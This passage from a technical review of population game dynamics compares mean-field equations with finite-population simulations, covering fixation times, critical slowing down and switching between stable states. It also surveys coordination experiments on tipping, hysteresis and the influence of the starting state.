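*Differential Equation Approximations for Population Games using Elementary Probability* (Kara and Martins, 2023) sets out the theorems behind this agreement. The basic one comes from a 1970 result by Thomas Kurtz, which Sandholm applied to population games. For any fixed length of time and any margin of error, if the population and the equation start from the same state, the probability that they differ by more than the margin at any point in that time tends to zero as the population size N grows. Michel Benaïm and Jörgen Weibull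 showed in 2003 that for large enough N this probability is at most 2exp(-ε²cN), where ε is the margin and c is a positive constant.

These theorems do not establish that a particular simulation is large enough. Kara and Martins give an explicit bound, but they aimed for a simple proof, and the bound is very cautious. For the running example at θ = 0.125, with a margin of 0.05 over 10 units of time, it applies only to populations of more than 10^40 players. Simulations show much smaller errors. In a mathematics thesis, *Approximation Properties of Evolutionary Dynamics in Continuous-Time Finite State Space Games*, Grassi (2026) found that the error shrank as 1/√N across a range of population sizes, so a hundred times as many players cut it to a tenth.

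Small errors matter most when a population starts near the border between two basins of attraction. Traulsen and colleagues derived a formula for the probability that a population of copiers without mutation ends in full cooperation. It matched simulations with as few as 20 players. In the running example, this probability is the area to the left of the starting value under a bell curve centred on the border, with a standard deviation of √(θ/N).

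The table applies this to h = 0.11 and θ = 0.1, where the border is at 39 per cent and the population starts at 40 per cent. The replicator equation predicts full cooperation every time.

| Players N | Runs that end in full cooperation |
|---|---|
| 100 | 49% |
| 1,000 | 81% |
| 10,000 | 99.9% |

The figure for 100 players is below one half because players do not meet themselves. A cooperator therefore has one fewer cooperator to meet than a defector, which raises the border by about 1.1 players. This effect is negligible in large populations, but with 100 players it cancels the whole advantage of starting above the border.

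Noise in copying does not affect the border in the mean-field equation, but it does affect the probability that a finite population ends in full cooperation. With θ = 1 instead of 0.1, only about 61 per cent of runs with 1,000 players end in full cooperation. Chance also makes the transition gradual, whereas the equation predicts a sudden jump. With 100 players and θ = 0.1, the share of runs that end in full cooperation rises from 16 to 84 per cent as h increases by about 0.06.

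### Theory against simulation in the aspiration model

Aguilar-Janita and colleagues compared theory with simulation for players who judge their payoff against an aspiration. They simulated 10,000 players with the Gillespie algorithm for about 100,000 units of time. For the theoretical curves, they solved the equation for an infinite population over 200 units of time.

The formulas closely match the simulations at moderate and strong noise, including at the abrupt transitions. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues also compared dx/dt with simulations across the whole range of x. This is a stricter test than comparing steady states, because different equations can share them.

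At weak noise, the theoretical and simulated levels of cooperation differ near some of the transitions. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues say this happens because the equation's solution has not settled after 200 time units where dx/dt is tiny. The mismatch therefore comes from comparing an early state with a late one and is not evidence against the equation. Solving the equation over the same length of time as the simulation would be a fairer test.

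Even 100,000 time units can be too short, because in the prisoner's dilemma described earlier, a highly cooperative population can take about six times as long to decline when noise is very weak. Aguilar-Janita and colleagues left the effect of population size for later work, so their results do not show how small a population can be before the formulas stop matching the simulations.

### Slow recovery near a fold

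Change is also slow near a fold. At a steady state under logit choice in the running example, a small disturbance dies out at the rate

λ = 1 - x(1 - x)/θ

At the fold x(1 - x) equals θ, so this rate is zero. Physicists call the effect critical slowing down. The population still receives random kicks but takes longer to recover from each one, so the kicks accumulate and the fluctuations grow. The variance of x is approximately

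x(1 - x)/(Nλ)

*Large Fluctuations and Fixation in Evolutionary Games* (Assaf and Mobilia, 2010) derives the corresponding result for copying in snowdrift games, where the spread around a long-lived mixture of the two strategies also widens as the pull towards that mixture weakens.

The table shows the mostly defecting state at θ = 0.125 as h approaches the fold at 0.133. The recovery time is how long a small disturbance takes to shrink by a factor of e.

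| Bonus h | Cooperation | Recovery time | Standard deviation, N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 2.1% | 1.2 | 0.16 points |
| 0.10 | 6.3% | 1.9 | 0.34 points |
| 0.12 | 8.9% | 2.8 | 0.48 points |
| 0.13 | 11.5% | 5.4 | 0.74 points |

Close to the fold, quartering the distance to it roughly doubles the recovery time. Slower recovery and rising variance could therefore be early signs of a coming jump, and researchers look for these signs in ecosystems and the climate.

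Rising variance is an imperfect warning sign of a jump, because it also appears before steep but smooth changes, such as the one just above the critical noise level of θ = 0.25, where there is no fold. Some jumps come without this warning. If players only copy and no cooperators are left, nothing fluctuates, even when h is about to pass the point where full defection loses stability. There is also no warning when the outcome switches because the border has passed the starting point, since the population was never at rest near a fold.

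In small populations the jump may come before the warning is visible. With 100 players at h = 0.13, the standard deviation would be about 7.4 percentage points. The border is only 6.8 points above the mostly defecting state, so the population would soon cross it by chance.

### Copying without mutation ends in one strategy

Without mutation, every finite population of copiers ends in full cooperation or full defection. In a stag hunt this happens quickly, and the important question is which of the two the population reaches. *Deterministic evolutionary game dynamics in finite populations* (2009) shows the contrast most clearly in the limit of no noise.

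According to calculations in the 2009 paper, a stag hunt population that starts at the border becomes uniform after N/2 steps on average, whereas a snowdrift population stays near its stable mixture and never becomes uniform.

With noise, a snowdrift population does leave its mixture eventually. For copying by the Fermi rule, Assaf and Mobilia find that the average time before one strategy takes over grows roughly as

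- √N exp[N(S - P)²/(2θM)] for full defection
- √N exp[N(T - R)²/(2θM)] for full cooperation

where M = (T - R) + (S - P). Take the snowdrift game with R = 3, S = 1, T = 5 and P = 0, whose stable mixture has one third cooperators, and set θ = 1. The exponential factor for defection is exp(N/6), which is 28 for 20 players and about 17 million for 100. The factor for cooperation is exp(2N/3), so a population that leaves the mixture almost always ends in full defection. Numerical solutions of the exact probabilities agreed closely with Assaf and Mobilia's formulas.

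Assaf and Mobilia's method also corrects a common approximation, which adds random noise of order 1/√N to the mean-field equation. This approximation describes typical fluctuations well but can misjudge rare events. In the exponent of the takeover time, it replaces the logarithm of the ratio between upward and downward rates with a quantity that never exceeds 2. Under the Fermi rule with D/θ = 4, for example, the logarithm is 4 but the approximation uses 1.93. Assaf and Mobilia found their method more accurate except when selection is weak.

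When noise is so high that payoffs hardly matter, takeover times grow much more slowly with N. Altrock and Traulsen (2008), in *Fixation times in evolutionary games under weak selection*, show that when a single cooperator's strategy takes over, the takeover lasts 2(N - 1) units of time on average, or 198 units for 100 players and about 20,000 for 10,000. With slightly less noise, this time depends on the payoffs only through the sum R - S - T + P. In the running example the sum is 1 for every h, so the bonus changes how often cooperators take over but, to a first approximation, not how long a takeover lasts.

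### How long a logit population stays in one state

Under logit choice, a population can reach any number of cooperators from any other, so it has a single stationary distribution. The probability of finding n cooperators after a long time does not depend on the initial number. In a bistable game this distribution has two peaks, and the population occasionally moves between them.

The height of the peaks, and the time between moves, follow from a balance condition. In the long run, moves from n to n + 1 cooperators must be as frequent as moves back. The ratio between the probabilities of neighbouring values of n is therefore the upward rate divided by the downward rate, and its logarithm is approximately

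ln((1 - x)/x) + D(x)/θ

Adding up these logarithms from one value of x to another shows that the probability of x is proportional to exp(-N U(x)), apart from a factor that matters little in large populations. In the running example at h = 0, where D(x) = x - 1/2,

U(x) = x ln x + (1 - x) ln(1 - x) + x(1 - x)/(2θ)

The function U has zero slope exactly where D(x) = θ ln(x/(1 - x)), which is the steady-state condition of the mean-field equation. Below θ = 0.25, U has minima at the two stable states and a maximum at x = 1/2, the border between them.

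To move from one valley to the other, the population has to pass x = 1/2, where U peaks. At θ = 0.125, U is 0.307 at the peak and -0.020 in the valleys, which lie at 2 and 98 per cent cooperation. The barrier is therefore about 0.327 per player, and the switching time scales as exp(0.327N). At θ = 0.2 the barrier is only about 0.036.

The exponential is not the whole switching time, because it also has a multiplying factor that depends on θ but hardly on N. Adding the expected waits at each step from one state to the other gives the last column:

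| Noise θ | Players N | exp(N × barrier) | Average switching time |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.125 | 20 | about 700 | about 12,500 |
| 0.125 | 100 | about 10^14 | about 3 × 10^15 |
| 0.2 | 100 | about 36 | roughly 1,000 |

With 100 players and θ = 0.2, a simulation of 200 time units would usually show two stable states, with the starting point determining which one the population reaches. Over 100,000 time units, the population would switch between them about a hundred times, and cooperation would average one half. Both results are correct for the same model over different lengths of time. With 10,000 players, the exponential factor in the switching time at θ = 0.2 is about 10^155, so the mean-field prediction of two permanent states holds for any practical length of time.

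A small bonus makes the stationary distribution very uneven. At θ = 0.125 and h = 0.01, a population of 100 spends about 2,000 times as long in the cooperative state as in the defecting one. Under logit choice, the favoured state switches at h = 0 for every population size N.

Under copying with mutation it changes at a slightly higher bonus. *Strategy abundance in 2x2 games for arbitrary mutation rates* (2008) proves, for many copying processes and any strength of selection, that cooperation is the more common strategy in the long run if and only if

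R(N - 2) + SN > TN + P(N - 2)

In the running example, h must therefore exceed 1/(N - 1), again because players do not meet themselves. This threshold is about 0.053 for 20 players and 0.010 for 100.

The small difference from zero still has an effect at h = 0 in large populations. Traulsen and Hauert show that when mutations are rare, the time a population spends in each uniform state depends on how easily a single mutant of each strategy takes over a population of the other. For the running example under the Fermi rule, their formula gives the ratio of time in defection to time in cooperation as exp[(1 - h(N - 1))/θ]. At h = 0 and θ = 0.5, the population spends about seven times as long in defection, whatever its size. However, the range of h over which defection keeps this advantage shrinks as N grows.

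### Metastable states when players copy and mutate

Ohtsuki and Kato (2014), in *Spatial effect on stochastic dynamics of bistable evolutionary games*, calculated how long populations stay in each state when players copy each other and occasionally mutate. Like the logit calculation above, theirs uses the logarithm of the ratio of upward to downward rates. The calculated lifetimes grow exponentially with N, and they also grow as payoffs influence copying more strongly. A state lasts longer the more its strategy earns when most players use it.

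One of their simulations had 50 players, 1 per cent mutation and the same payoff advantage as the running example at h = 0. Cooperation stayed near 3 or 97 per cent for long periods and occasionally jumped between the two levels.

The exponential growth in lifetime depends on players meeting at random. The work of So and colleagues also covers a ring of small groups whose members sometimes swap places with members of neighbouring groups. When the ring is longer than a critical length, the lifetime of the less favoured state stops growing with the size of the ring, because a cluster of the other strategy that becomes large enough in one place then spreads through the ring. Lifetimes calculated for well-mixed populations can therefore greatly overestimate how long a state lasts when players meet mostly their neighbours.

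Black, Traulsen and Galla (2012), in *Mixing times in evolutionary game dynamics*, measured how long the initial state affects a population whose members copy each other's strategies and sometimes mutate. Their mixing time is the time until the probabilities of the population's possible states come within a set distance of the stationary distribution. In a coordination game, where the best reply is to match the other player, a population that starts near one stable state soon settles around it, and the probability of finding it near the other then rises very slowly. The mixing time grows exponentially with the population size N.

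Noise has opposite effects on takeover time without mutation and mixing time with mutation, so results about one don't carry over to the other. In a coordination game, less noise makes takeover faster but mixing slower. In a game with a stable mixture, less noise makes takeover slower but mixing faster, because the population moves directly to the mixture.

### Testing whether a simulated jump is real

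Simulations are more convincing if they vary the run length, population size and initial conditions, because a short run, a small population or a particular start can each produce a misleading result.

**Population size.** Comparing several values of N shows whether a change becomes sharper in larger populations. A useful measure is N times the variance of x. Under logit choice in the running example at h = 0, its long-run value is:

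| Noise θ | What the equation predicts | N = 100 | N = 10,000 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.3 | one stable state | 1.2 | 1.5 |
| 0.25 | the cusp, where two states merge | 2.9 | 29 |
| 0.125 | two stable states | 23 | 2,300 |

With one stable state, the measure levels off as N grows. At the cusp it grows as √N, and with two stable states it grows in proportion to N.

A peak in fluctuations at a single N is therefore not evidence of a phase transition. In *Stochastic Diversity Stabilization in Nonlinear Competitive Dynamics*, Ou (2026) studied random shocks to the shares of several competing types and found such a peak in a measure of diversity. N in that model is the number of types, not the number of players. The peak's height was 0.7 with 10 types, 0.6 with 20 and 0.5 with 40. Ou concluded that the change was smooth, because a continuous phase transition would have made the peak grow with N. The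 height varied by about 20 per cent between independent runs, so these figures rule out strong growth but do not show that the peak shrinks.

The large values in the bottom row of the table appear only if the population has time to switch between its two states. At θ = 0.125, a run of practical length with 10,000 players stays near one state and gives a value of about 0.025 instead of 2,300. Ou treats a run as settled when the average diversity over successive stretches of 100 steps changes by less than 0.0001 five times in a row. This rule suits a system with one stable state, but it can hide the problem in a bistable population, which could meet it long before its first switch.

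Simulations started near full defection and near full cooperation should end at the same level of cooperation if the starting point no longer affects the population. Hauert and McAvoy warn that even calculated stationary distributions can depend on the starting point in practice, although they should not.

If the two runs disagree, repeating them with different N helps to identify the cause. If the cause is a tiny dx/dt, as in the aspiration model at weak noise, the population takes nearly the same time to settle with 10,000 players as with 100,000. If the population has to cross a barrier by chance, the time grows exponentially with N. At θ = 0.2 in the running example, doubling the population from 100 to 200 makes the average time to switch about 36 times as long.

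## Have jumps, hysteresis and dependence on the start been seen in experiments?

Experimenters have observed jumps, hysteresis and dependence on the start in coordination games. Most of the evidence comes from small fixed groups, whose members learn how their partners behave. Experiments with such groups can show that the same payoffs support different outcomes, but a large population of strangers may respond differently to the same change in payoffs. A few experiments come closer to that setting by using random partners or much larger groups.

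### Sweeping the cost of effort up and down

Romero (2011), in *The Effect of Hysteresis on Equilibrium Selection in Coordination Games*, tested for hysteresis with 128 students in fixed groups of four. In each round, every student chose an effort of 6 or 1.5 and earned the lowest effort in the group, in dollars, minus c dollars per unit of their own effort. Low effort paid 1.5(1 - c) dollars whatever the others chose. High effort paid 6(1 - c) dollars if all four students chose it and 1.5 - 6c otherwise.

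Sixteen groups played 60 rounds in which c rose from -0.05 to 1.05 and then fell back. For the other sixteen, c fell first and then rose. When c is negative, high effort is the better choice whatever the others do, and when c is above 1, low effort is. Between 0 and 1, both "all high" and "all low" are self-sustaining. Each group spent three rounds at c = 0.5 on the way out and three more on the way back:

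| Order of costs | Rounds at c = 0.5 | Cost was | Students choosing high effort | Groups with all four choosing high effort |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Low, high, low | 16-18 | rising | 88% | 85% |
| Low, high, low | 45-47 | falling | 71% | 56% |
| High, low, high | 19-21 | falling | 35% | 13% |
| High, low, high | 45-47 | rising | 72% | 69% |

Groups in the last two rows faced the same payoffs both times, yet a temporary cut in cost raised successful coordination from 13 to 69 per cent. The individual and group figures also show that groups split into two kinds. If 72 per cent of students had chosen high effort independently, all four members of a group would have done so only about 27 per cent of the time.

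Romero predicted this pattern from logit choice, which he writes with λ = 1/θ. If each of the other N - 1 members chooses high effort with probability x, high effort has a payoff advantage of (xH - xL)(x^(N-1) - c), where xH and xL are the two effort levels. Folds exist when λ exceeds

λ* = (N/(N - 1))^N / (xH - xL)

For two players this is 4/(xH - xL). Since a = xH - xL, this agrees with the earlier condition that θ must be below a/4. The numerator falls from 4 for pairs to 3.16 for groups of four and approaches 2.72 as groups grow, so larger groups can have folds at slightly higher noise.

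In Romero's experiment, folds require the noise θ to be below about $1.42. Below that value, there is always a bistable range of costs c. When θ is only slightly below $1.42, the range lies near c = 0.07. Solving Romero's equation shows that the range includes c = 0.5 only when θ is below about $0.55.

One feature of the data does not fit the logit account. Under that account, once a group has passed through a cost of 1.05, where low effort is dominant, only the direction of the sweep should matter. But when the cost fell to 0.5, 56 per cent of the groups that had begun at low cost coordinated on high effort, against 13 per cent of those that had begun at high cost. The groups that began at low cost had cooperated before, and their members apparently remembered it. Players in a large population with random partners would have no such shared memory.

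Second, 66 per cent of students in the first set still chose high effort at c = 0.99. They could gain about 4 cents over the safe choice but would lose about $4.46 if anyone else in their group chose low effort. The logit equation can sustain high effort at that cost only if θ is about half a cent or less. With so little noise, nearly everyone in a group that sustained high effort would choose it, but a third of the students chose low effort.

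Romero used one sweep speed and no groups with a constant cost. Some of the difference between rising and falling costs could therefore come from the delay that occurs in any sweep at finite speed, even without two stable states. Holding the cost at c = 0.5 for longer would show whether the difference persists.

### Do groups get stuck, or do they differ from the start?

Other economists have moved groups to a better outcome with temporary changes. Romero recounts a 2006 experiment by Brandts and Cooper in which bonuses raised effort, which stayed above its original level after the bonuses ended. In another 2006 experiment, Weber started with small groups and gradually enlarged them to 12 people. Some of these groups kept up high effort, but groups that started with 12 members never reached it.

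The border between basins rises with group size, which helps to explain Weber's result. At a cost of 0.5 and without noise, the border is 50 per cent high effort in a pair and 94 per cent in a group of 12. A group that already chooses high effort can stay there as it grows, but in a new group of 12, nearly everyone would have to start with high effort. Arifovic, Hommes and colleagues (2020) add in *Ten Isn’t Large! Group Size and Coordination in a Large-Scale Experiment* that newcomers in Weber's study had to learn about the group's history for high effort to last.

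*Evidence from a long-term experiment that collective risks change social norms* suggests that norms can produce a similar lag. Participants spent 30 days playing a game in which cooperation could avert a shared loss. A higher risk of loss led to stronger norms of cooperation, and these norms eroded less when the risk changed.

Groups may settle in different states because their members differ, rather than by accident. In a 1991 experiment, Van Huyck and colleagues had groups repeatedly play a game in which payoffs depended on the group's median choice. Whatever median emerged in the first round persisted, and they attributed the outcome to the "historical accident of the initial median". But a group of cautious people might produce a low median in every round because they are cautious, even if the first median had no effect on their later choices.

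Al-Ubaydli (2009), in *How large looms the ghost of the past?*, separated the two explanations by assigning the starting point at random. Seven players chose between a safe option that always paid $3 and a risky one that paid $5 if most players chose it and $1 otherwise. In some groups, four of the seven were computer players that all made the same randomly determined choice for two rounds, which fixed the majority. The three humans then played a last round without the computer players. In the comparison groups, all seven players were human, and six of them split into two groups of three for the last round.

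| Majority in the first two rounds | Set by computers: groups of three that kept it | Set by people: groups of three that kept it |
|---|---|---|
| Risky option | 9 of 9 | 6 of 6 |
| Safe option | 3 of 10 | 6 of 6 |

With human majorities, a good history appears to raise the chance of a good final round by 100 percentage points, but with random ones the effect is 30 points. Al-Ubaydli concludes that natural variation exaggerates the effect of precedent more than threefold. He suggests that attitudes to risk explain part of the difference, because people who chose the risky option in the first round also tolerated more risk in a separate test.

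The randomised test is limited because players knew that chance had determined the computers' choices, so a bad history told them little about the people they would play with next. A history made by those people would be informative, which is part of how precedent works outside the laboratory. The estimate of 30 points is also uncertain (p = 0.08). Recovery is easy in a group of three, because a player who takes the risky option needs only one of the other two to form a majority. The risky option is therefore worthwhile on average if each of them chooses it with a probability above 29 per cent.

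### The size of the basin when partners change

Stag hunts with changing partners are closer to the well-mixed model. *The Determinants of Efficient Behavior in Coordination Games* (Dal Bó, Fréchette and Kim, 2020) combined data from eight earlier experiments with a new one in which no two people met more than once. In the new experiment, participants played 16 games, all with R = 90 and P = 60, in each of 15 rounds. The main treatment had 70 participants in four sessions.

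Dal Bó and colleagues measure the basin of stag as the largest probability of meeting a hare hunter at which hunting stag still pays. This equals 1 - x*. The table gives nine of the games, ordered by the border, and the percentage who chose stag:

| T | S | Border x* | First round | Last round |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 85 | 10 | 91% | 40% | 9% |
| 85 | 40 | 80% | 60% | 50% |
| 65 | 20 | 62% | 47% | 20% |
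| 65 | 30 | 55% | 56% | 36% |
| 45 | 20 | 47% | 59% | 40% |
| 65 | 40 | 44% | 73% | 84% |
| 25 | 10 | 43% | 63% | 57% |
| 45 | 30 | 40% | 74% | 80% |
| 25 | 40 | 24% | 84% | 97% |

People choose stag more often as its basin grows, without a sharp jump, and the relation strengthens with experience. Two games with almost the same border, at 43 and 44 per cent, ended with 57 and 84 per cent choosing stag. Stag is risk dominant when the border is below 50 per cent, but this did not guarantee that most people would choose it.

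Between the first and last rounds, the share choosing stag moved away from the border in 13 of the 16 games, as the mean-field equation predicts. In the other three, the share started above the border and fell. The starting share was higher in games with more favourable payoffs, so better payoffs both lowered the border and raised the starting share. Theoretical phase diagrams usually hold the starting share fixed.

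Averages also hide differences between sessions. In the game with T = 25 and S = 10, as participants gained experience, the share choosing stag exceeded 90 per cent in one session and fell below 20 per cent in another. Two separate stable states would produce such a split, but so might chance differences in caution between groups of about 17 people.

Attitudes to risk do not seem to explain the results. In a second treatment, Dal Bó and colleagues paid people in lottery tickets, a method meant to make them act as if they were neutral to risk, and behaviour in the last round did not differ significantly between treatments. This is a stronger test than Al-Ubaydli's correlation between risk tolerance and choices, although it concerns average behaviour and not why particular groups diverge.

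The setting mattered more. Participants chose stag much more often when they played one game instead of 16 at once. In the game with T = 65 and S = 20, the share choosing stag rose with experience even though hare is risk dominant. In the eight earlier experiments, where the basin of stag was between 10 and 50 per cent, the share choosing stag by the eighth round ranged from 0 to 90 per cent. A formula that uses only the payoffs cannot predict where in this range a particular group will end up.

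### A jump in societies of twenty

Andreoni, Nikiforakis and Siegenthaler (2020), in *Predicting Social Tipping and Norm Change in Controlled Experiments*, came closest to producing a jump by changing incentives slowly in a mixed population. A computer randomly paired the 20 people in each society in every round. Each person chose blue or green and paid a penalty if their partner chose the other colour. At first everyone earned more from blue, and all the societies settled on it. People's preferences then switched to green one by one, until everyone would have been better off if the whole society had switched to green.

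If b is the gain from choosing the preferred colour and p the maximum penalty, the share of people choosing green must exceed

0.5 - 0.5b/p

before green pays for someone who expects no influence on others. This is the border of the running example with h = b/(2p). Andreoni and colleagues compared three borders, and in a fourth treatment they let participants choose the size of the penalty:

| Border | Equivalent bonus h | Societies that switched to green |
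|---|---|---|
| 43% | 0.07 | 0 of 6 |
| 30% | 0.20 | 6 of 6 |
| 23% | 0.27 | 5 of 6 |
| set by participants, average 40% | 0.10 | 1 of 6 |

Their model predicted a sharp drop in the chance of switching when the border rises above about 35 per cent, and its predictions were correct for 23 of the 24 societies. They estimated two of its parameters from these experiments, but the model also predicted well when they fitted it to half of the treatments and tested it on the others.

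Logit choice could produce the same contrast between the three fixed borders. In the running example, noise θ between about 0.1 and 0.16 puts the upward fold between h = 0.07 and h = 0.20. But most of the participants who switched early would have earned more if everyone had stayed with blue, which suggests that they wanted to bring about change and were not just making mistakes. Under copying or logit choice, nobody gives up payoff now to influence what others do later.

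Expectations also changed the outcome when the payoffs stayed the same. With the border still at 43 per cent, five of six societies switched after a poll let participants state which colour they preferred, and four of six switched when the instructions included information about preferences in other societies. Only one of six switched when participants got faster feedback about other people's choices. The poll changed neither b nor p, so a diagram with only payoffs on its axes would not show its effect.

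### Is a group of ten large?

Most coordination experiments use groups of 16 people or fewer. Arifovic and colleagues linked laboratories in Amsterdam and Valencia to compare groups of 10 with groups of 78 to 90. Participants had money in an imaginary bank and chose in each of 50 rounds whether to withdraw it or wait. Waiting paid 2 if everyone waited, less as more people withdrew, and eventually nothing. People who withdrew got the early interest rate, r, unless too many others did the same. If everyone withdrew, each person got 1.

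At r = 1.33, waiting earns more if over half the group waits, but at r = 1.54 at least 70 per cent must wait for the two choices to earn the same.

| Early interest r | Share who must wait | Groups of 10 | Groups of 78 to 90 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1.33 | 50% | 6 of 6 waited | 4 of 4 waited |
| 1.54 | 70% | 5 waited, 5 withdrew, 2 followed random forecasts | 8 of 8 withdrew |

The "random forecasts" were public announcements that many or few people would withdraw, and participants knew they had no factual basis. At r = 1.54, some groups saw a forecast of many withdrawals in the first paid round, and the others saw a forecast of few. In the large groups, 64 per cent withdrew after the forecast of many and 31 per cent after the forecast of few. Both figures are above the border of 30 per cent, though the second only just, and all eight groups ended in a bank run.

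Chance alone would make small groups less predictable, because one person in a group of ten can move it across the border. But the large groups were also more cautious. Between the first and second paid rounds, 18 per cent of people in large groups changed from waiting to withdrawing, against 10 per cent in small groups. Arifovic and colleagues suggest that people find a crowd harder to trust, or that they see less chance of influencing it. Either way, how people revise their choices depends on group size, and the formulas for finite populations do not allow for this dependence. Scaling up results from small groups can therefore give wrong predictions even if the mathematics of random fluctuations is correct.

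The effect of group size depends on the payoffs. At r = 1.33 group size made no difference, and it also seems to make none when groups are too large for their members to trust one another at all. Arifovic and colleagues cite a 1990 experiment by Van Huyck and colleagues in which groups of 14 to 16 quickly fell to the lowest effort, while pairs could reach the highest.

### Two levels of giving in Honduran villages

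Papamichalis, Christakis and Fu (2025), in *Group Cooperation Diverges onto Durable Low versus High Paths*, looked for two stable states outside the laboratory. They recruited 2,591 people in 134 Honduran villages and put them in fixed, anonymous groups of five for ten rounds. In each round a player could give up to 12 lempiras to a common pot, which was doubled and shared equally, so the player got back only 0.4 lempiras for each one given. In a well-mixed population that copied higher earners, contributions would fall to zero.

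Average giving fell only from just over 7 to about 6 lempiras. A statistical model with two hidden states placed players in either a low state, averaging 4.09 lempiras, or a high state, averaging 9.05. Players in the low state had a 99.1 per cent chance of staying there in the next round, and players in the high state had a 97.4 per cent chance. Villages were more likely than not to finish with high giving if at least about 60 per cent of players gave more than 5.75 lempiras in the first round.

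Players who gave less than 5.75 lempiras tended to give more in the next round, and those who gave more tended to give less, so 5.75 lempiras is a stable steady state. Papamichalis and colleagues call it a tipping point, but it does not separate two basins of attraction. Their theoretical model also treats it as an attractor, from which the population can later split into two types. The 60 per cent figure is a better candidate for a critical mass.

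That figure, too, has a simpler explanation. The two states describe individual players, and if generous people stay generous, villages that start with many of them will finish high even if players don't influence each other. Players saw no results from other groups, so they could influence each other only within their groups of five. The evidence that they did depends on the method. In one regression, what group members gave in the previous round had almost no effect on a player's giving. In another, which used earlier contributions to isolate the effect of the group, giving followed the others' previous contributions almost one for one. A one-for-one response would tend to keep a group near any level it reached, so its outcome would depend on where it started even without two separate basins.

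The study did not vary the payoffs, so it cannot show a jump or hysteresis. Graded contributions also make the results hard to compare with two-strategy models, since a village average of 6 lempiras could come from everyone giving half or from half the people giving everything.

### How people revise their choices

The predicted size of a jump depends on the update rule and the noise, and few studies have measured either directly. Grujić and Lenaerts (2020) noted in *Do people imitate when making decisions?* that there was surprisingly little evidence on whether people copy more successful opponents when games are repeated.

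*Human strategy updating in evolutionary games* (2010) replaced the computer players in a spatial model with people, recorded their choices in many situations, and found that they changed strategy spontaneously more often than many models assume. In *Consistent Strategy Updating in Spatial and Non-Spatial Behavioral Experiments*, the chance of switching rose with the payoff lead of the best neighbour who used the other strategy, as under the Fermi rule. Random-looking switches became rarer over time but remained common. Both patterns appeared whether or not players had fixed positions on a grid.

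When players copy each other, random changes of strategy (mutations) shrink the bistable range and can remove it, so their frequency matters. But the measured frequency may be too high. The researchers counted a change as a mutation if a player dropped a strategy that all four neighbours were also using. In a prisoner's dilemma, a cooperator among four cooperators earns more by defecting, so some of these changes may be deliberate attempts to exploit neighbours.

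Simple copying can also predict a dependence on the start that people do not show. *Social Experiments in the Mesoscale* simulated a spatial prisoner's dilemma on the same 13 by 13 grid as its experiment, with players who always copied their most successful neighbour. Cooperation ended either at zero or close to 100 per cent, depending on the starting pattern, and never settled at the level observed among people. More than 70 per cent of human choices were consistent with this copying rule, but with only two possible actions, many choices will match a rule by chance.

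Papamichalis and colleagues fitted a noisy copying process to the Honduran data. The model predicted that 64 per cent of high contributors would stay high over the session, close to the 69 per cent observed. But it also predicted that 35 per cent of low contributors would become high contributors, and only 18 per cent did. The model assumes that everyone follows the same rule, and it left out something that kept people at low contributions. That might be lasting differences between individuals, which also complicate the evidence on precedent.
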